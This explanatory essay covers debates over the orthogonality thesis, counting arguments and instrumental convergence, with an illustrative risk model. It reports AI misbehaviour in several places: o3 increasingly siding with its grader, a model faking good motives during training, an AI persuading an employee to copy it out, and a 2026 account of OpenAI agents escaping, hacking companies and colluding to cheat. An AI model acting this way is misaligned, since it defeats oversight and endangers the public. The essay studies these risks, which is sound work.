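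Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own training data. They got the same broad improvement in GPT-OSS-20B, which also became better at resisting prompts to adopt a bad character. The effect was much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect their data wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

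Good values may also fail to survive later training. In a study that used AI agents to fix alignment failures, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap matters because o3 became more inclined to side with its grader during that kind of training. Developers could train values last, but a model that already seeks reward might learn from that training only what its graders want to see.

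## How the disagreement changes confidence that alignment can be achieved

Arbital draws two lessons from the thesis: a nice AI is possible, so superintelligences need not all be selfish, and a botched AI won't correct itself. The first is a reason for more confidence in alignment and the second a reason for less, so learning that the thesis is true shouldn't by itself make anyone more pessimistic.

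The Arbital entry contrasts the thesis with "inevitablist" views, on which an AI ends up with the same goal however people build it. Alignment research would be futile if every AI came to care only about its own survival, and unnecessary if even an AI built to make paperclips decided that its goal was stupid and devoted itself to the good of all sapient life. The research is therefore worth doing only if an AI's goals depend at least partly on how people build it.

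### Why a failure of the thesis could be bad news

Christiano expected that most ways the thesis could be false would be bad news, because human values are more likely than the goal of making paperclips to handicap a powerful agent. People who hope the thesis is false usually imagine instead that a machine would become kinder as it became more intelligent.

If superintelligences could pursue only something like an internal reward signal, for example, the orthogonality thesis would be false and nobody could build a benevolent superintelligence. Developers who wanted an AI to care about people could build only a weak one.

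Christiano gave little weight to the hopeful kind of failure, writing that philosophers may take inevitability seriously but that it "doesn't really seem plausible".

That was in 2015, and the evidence since then is mixed. Language models have picked up many human values from human writing, so a benign failure now seems less far-fetched for such models. But reinforcement learning made OpenAI's o3 increasingly side with its grader, which is a mild version of what Christiano feared.

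### A simple model of the disagreement

A small model shows how much these possibilities matter. Let *b* be the chance that capability brings benign aims however developers train the AI, and *h* the chance that it brings harmful aims however they train it. Otherwise the AI's goals are open, and alignment fails with probability *m*. Then

> P(bad aims) = *h* + (1 − *b* − *h*) · *m*

The figures below are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these probabilities.

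| Case | *b* | *h* | *m* | P(bad aims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.285 |
| Benign aims more likely | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Harmful aims more likely | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.355 |
| Alignment less likely to fail | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.095 |

Raising *b* from 5 to 20 per cent lowers the risk by only 4.5 percentage points, because alignment would have succeeded anyway in most of the cases where capability would bring benign aims. Reducing *m* from 30 to 10 per cent lowers the risk by 19 points. Better training and testing could also reduce *m* by making alignment less likely to fail. Researchers may learn more about *b* and *h*, but those depend on how minds work.

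How much the dispute over the thesis matters depends on how hard someone thinks alignment is. The next table starts with *b* at 5 per cent and *h* at zero, then changes one of them.

| Chance that alignment fails if goals are open | Starting risk | Risk if *b* is 20% | Risk if *h* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 14.3% |
| 30% | 28.5% | 24.0% | 35.5% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 76.0% | 90.8% |

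Someone who thinks alignment is easy has little to gain from a higher *b*, but should worry about Christiano's bad news, because a 10 per cent chance of harmful aims triples the risk. For someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless, harmful aims add almost nothing to the risk, while a better chance of benign aims cuts it by 14 percentage points. Pessimists therefore have the most reason to hope that the thesis fails in a benign way, though they are often the most convinced that it won't.

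Someone who found the argument from moral truths persuasive would noticeably lower their estimate of the risk. Setting *b* to the generous estimate of 44 per cent for that argument reduces the starting risk from 28.5 per cent to 16.8 per cent, while the more sceptical estimate of 6 per cent reduces it only to 28.2 per cent.

Optimism about *b* can also make developers careless. If a company raised its estimate of *b* from 5 to 20 per cent and then cut back its safety work, so that *m* rose from 30 to 36 per cent, the risk would rise slightly, from 28.5 to 28.8 per cent.

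The model's main simplification is that capability either determines an AI's aims or has no effect on them. If capability only partly moved those aims towards human values, alignment would be easier and *m* would be lower. Most of the experimental evidence concerns partial effects like this. When a few million tokens of ethical advice greatly improve a language model's conduct, the result is weak evidence on whether capability makes every AI good, but it does suggest that there is some tendency towards human values that developers can build on.

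### From possible goals to likely ones

A traditional argument for a high *m* is that an AI could have any of a vast range of goals, and only a tiny part of that range is compatible with human survival. Without a good reason to expect otherwise, the argument goes, the AI's goals will probably be deadly.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticizes a version of this argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it waits for a chance to gain power. According to this version, training should usually produce schemers, because many different goals could give an AI a reason to scheme, but only a few would make it sincerely do what its developers want.

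Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. Suppose a neural network is learning to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers to each. In an experiment they cite, the network was trained on 992 of these questions. The number of ways to answer the rest has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways get almost every sum wrong. If training picked among them at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new questions, but networks do learn to answer new questions correctly.

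Neural networks can learn the wrong thing. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but scored below 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would score 50. These networks were close to the one that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5 per cent. Ordinary training did not produce them because it strongly favours some solutions over others.

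Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely unless there is a reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The answer is one third if you join two random points on the edge, one half if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line at right angles to it, and one quarter if you pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. The phrase "random goal" is at least as ambiguous as "random line".

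Several readers of Belrose and Pope's essay defended a more careful kind of counting, which gives simpler possibilities more weight. The rule for addition is short, while an arbitrary list of answers to all 100 million questions would take about 179 megabytes. This weighted counting therefore predicts that the network will learn to add, so the parallel argument doesn't refute it.

But the simplest goal that fits the training may not be the one developers intended. One reader argued that almost any goal fits the training if the AI is clever enough to scheme. For example, an AI that wanted to maximize blackness could give all the right answers in training to get a chance to pursue that goal later.

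Another reader asked what counting the possibilities contributes once they are weighted by how likely they are. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, infinitely many values for its bias remain possible, but we can be confident that the true value is near 0.6. The same reader mentioned the agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the new levels.

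In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a defender of counting arguments said that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of picking an AI at random. The essay's author replied that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce something smarter than a mouse would produce anything with legs, yet evolution has produced many clever animals with legs. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that selects for not killing people as reliably as evolution selected for legs.

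In the defender's own illustrative estimate, a random superintelligent network has about a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly. Starting from a model that had learned from human text raised the chance to roughly 20 per cent, and later training raised it to perhaps 50. Training accounts for nearly all of the final estimate, which suggests that we can learn very little about whether a trained network will be friendly by counting possible networks. Anyone who accepts figures like these should focus on studying the training.

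Belrose and Pope are right that counting goals can't establish a high *m*, but refuting that argument doesn't justify their estimate that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Training on insecure code made GPT-4o malicious, though nobody had asked for that. Even if scheming is that unlikely, an AI could have bad aims without hiding them.

Another reason for their optimism is that they regard goals as patterns in behaviour, with no "true" goal underneath. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans and picks the one that a built-in classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that searching through more plans would lead the system to exploit quirks in the classifier, such as by telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than to blackmail the hospital's managers. This is plausible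 for a system with a narrow classifier, but less reassuring about agents that understand the world and can tell which of their plans would work.

### Whether an AI with alien motives could be safe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts *m* very high. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods or understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It argues that such an AI would very likely pursue goals, very likely the wrong ones, and that building it would be lethally dangerous.

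Others who take the danger seriously give lower figures. In a sceptical essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports that the writer Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that 10 per cent over 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, and that he actually thinks the risk is above 50 per cent.

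Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts much of the pessimists' picture and takes seriously the worry that training will give AIs a mix of strange drives that happened to earn reward. But he argues that such an AI need not be disastrous, because developers need an AI that follows instructions safely and turns down opportunities to go rogue, not one whose long-term goals would be safe to pursue with unlimited power.

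For that purpose, an AI's motives about its own actions matter more than its motives about distant outcomes. A bank clerk who would never steal can be trusted with the cash, even if he wants the bank nationalized and has odd reasons for not stealing. Carlsmith likewise thinks an AI's reasons needn't resemble human virtue, provided they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

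He compares this to image recognition. Small changes to a picture can make a program misidentify it when a person wouldn't, so the program evidently doesn't recognize images the way people do. It can still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those it was trained on.

Alignment could require very high reliability. Suppose an AI gets 1,000 independent chances to seize power and has a 99.9 per cent probability of refusing each one. The probability that it refuses them all is only 37 per cent (0.999^1000). If the probability of each refusal is 99.999 per cent, that rises to 99 per cent. Real refusals wouldn't be independent, since the same motive lies behind all of them, so an AI might refuse every time or give in as soon as one kind of situation arose.

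Carlsmith concedes several difficulties. An AI that also cares about some long-term result might look for the "nearest unblocked strategy", the closest plan that its scruples don't forbid. For example, an AI that won't copy itself to an outside server might persuade an employee to do it. An AI could also fake good motives during training. And it's harder to predict how an AI with strange motives will act in new situations, which matters because developers may have to get the first dangerous case right.

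His argument is mainly about AIs of intermediate capability, which could help people make later AIs safe. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power, and he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm at the prospect of having to do so. He wrote the essay before he joined Anthropic, as he notes in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025).

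Carlsmith and MIRI both allow that a highly capable AI could have alien goals, so settling the orthogonality thesis wouldn't settle their dispute. They disagree about how strongly good behaviour in today's models supports predictions about more powerful ones. Carlsmith finds it plausible that if strange drives produce fairly safe behaviour now, they can do so in more powerful systems too. This inference is reasonable when the new situations resemble the old ones. But no current model has had a realistic chance to take over the world, and capable models often suspect when they are being tested. Their record is therefore limited evidence of how a model would behave if it had such a chance.

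The pessimists' predictions are also hard to test. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could refute. If good behaviour in current models doesn't count against their view because the danger appears only in stronger ones, they need to say what would count against it before those stronger models exist.

### Whether bad goals would lead AIs to seek power

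An AI with bad aims wouldn't necessarily threaten humanity's survival. For example, one that wanted to write terrible poetry might simply do that. The usual argument that such AIs would be dangerous is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would all want power and resources. If the chance of bad aims is 28.5 per cent and nine in ten AIs with bad aims would try to take over and succeed, the chance of a takeover is about 26 per cent. If only three in ten would, it is about 9 per cent. So disagreement about instrumental convergence can matter as much as disagreement about alignment itself.

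Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that instrumental convergence deserves much less weight. Readers had responded to Arepo's earlier criticism of the orthogonality thesis by saying that the thesis was only one part of the case and that instrumental convergence supplied much of the rest.

Arepo makes three main criticisms of instrumental convergence. It belongs to a class of sweeping predictions, made before there was any evidence, that have rarely come true. Its definition is so unclear that it may not predict anything about the real world, and Arepo suspects that nobody can fix this. And on the most charitable reading, its predictions about AI have turned out to be poor. Arepo thinks the idea nevertheless has a large, often unstated influence on forecasts of AI takeover. Arepo admits to not being an expert and calls the essay a work in progress.

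Instrumental convergence makes a definite claim about which plans work, so the charge that it is too vague to predict anything seems too strong. In Yudkowsky's example, explorers who found a huge machine strung with superconducting cables could infer, before they knew what it was for, that technologically advanced aliens had built it, because such cables are useful for many purposes.

But an AI won't always choose a plan that would be useful to it. Its choice also depends on what else it cares about, how it searches for plans and which habits it learned in training. An AI that could finish its work faster by taking over another team's computers might not think of doing so, or might think it wrong. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes the related argument that the case for an AI catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none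 of the leading defences establishes a version that is strong enough.

Bostrom counts goal preservation among the convergent instrumental goals, but the peer-reviewed paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality alone doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. On this view, an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. That may be right, but an agent like Gandhi still has his old goal when he compares the likely results and decides whether to swallow the pill, and developers could build an AI that decides the same way.

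Both sides have argued about events in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI escaped onto the internet and, in July, began hacking other companies. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Some sacrificed themselves for others, which fits Bostrom's remark that a program with many copies has little reason to preserve any particular one. Arepo criticizes people for using instrumental convergence to explain the same episode, the attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

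Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will acquire resources, so the episode counts in its favour, but it doesn't show why the agents behaved that way. Brad Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, suggests that a model could come to want power through reinforcement learning or the character it adopts, without reasoning that power would serve some further goal. Such a model might be excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether its overall plan could work, so it could do serious damage while attempting a takeover that had no chance of success.

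If so, AIs could be dangerous even if Arepo is right that instrumental reasoning is a bad guide to current ones. Brad Taylor expects this kind of risk to arrive earlier than the classic one, because a model that misjudges its chances will act before it is strong enough to win.

### What each side would do differently

MIRI considers the urgent task political, because if alignment will almost certainly fail with present methods, modest improvements don't help much and the safest course is not to build superintelligence with those methods. *The Problem* holds that "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" can still avert catastrophe. Anyone who puts *m* at 5 per cent will think such a policy sacrifices far too much, and evidence about orthogonality is unlikely to change their mind.

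Carlsmith would have developers shape an AI's motives by training it to reject opportunities to go rogue, and restrict its options by limiting how many such opportunities it gets. They would then use moderately capable AIs to help make the next generation safer. Brad Taylor also wants more work on restricting what AIs can do, because this protects people from a reckless AI as well as a calculating one.

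Belrose and Pope would study which patterns in the training data a model carries over to unfamiliar situations, and would spend little effort guarding against models that secretly scheme. Arepo wants safety researchers to replace instrumental convergence with an evidence-based framework. Arepo also worries that takeover scenarios divert effort from more useful work and may cause harm by justifying "warlike and nationalistic sentiment".

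Much of the field already works on current methods without having settled this disagreement. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, traces the approach to a 2016 essay by Christiano. Christiano argued that people might build human-level AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and that nobody would know how to align it. He thought researchers should therefore start working on that case at once, and this has become more or less the standard view.

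The value of *b* matters more directly in a dispute about whether to make AIs better at philosophy. Some researchers want to speed up progress in conceptual reasoning, the kind needed for problems that no experiment or proof can settle, because they expect it to help safety research more than it helps AIs to scheme. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) expects the opposite, arguing that today's AIs are already somewhat misaligned and are safe partly because they are bad at this kind of reasoning. An AI that reasoned better might work out what its jumble of motives implied and pursue it consistently.

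Someone who thinks reflection leads towards moral truth has an extra reason to support research on making AIs better at reflection, because it could also improve their values. If reflection only makes an AI's existing values more consistent, developers should get those values right first.
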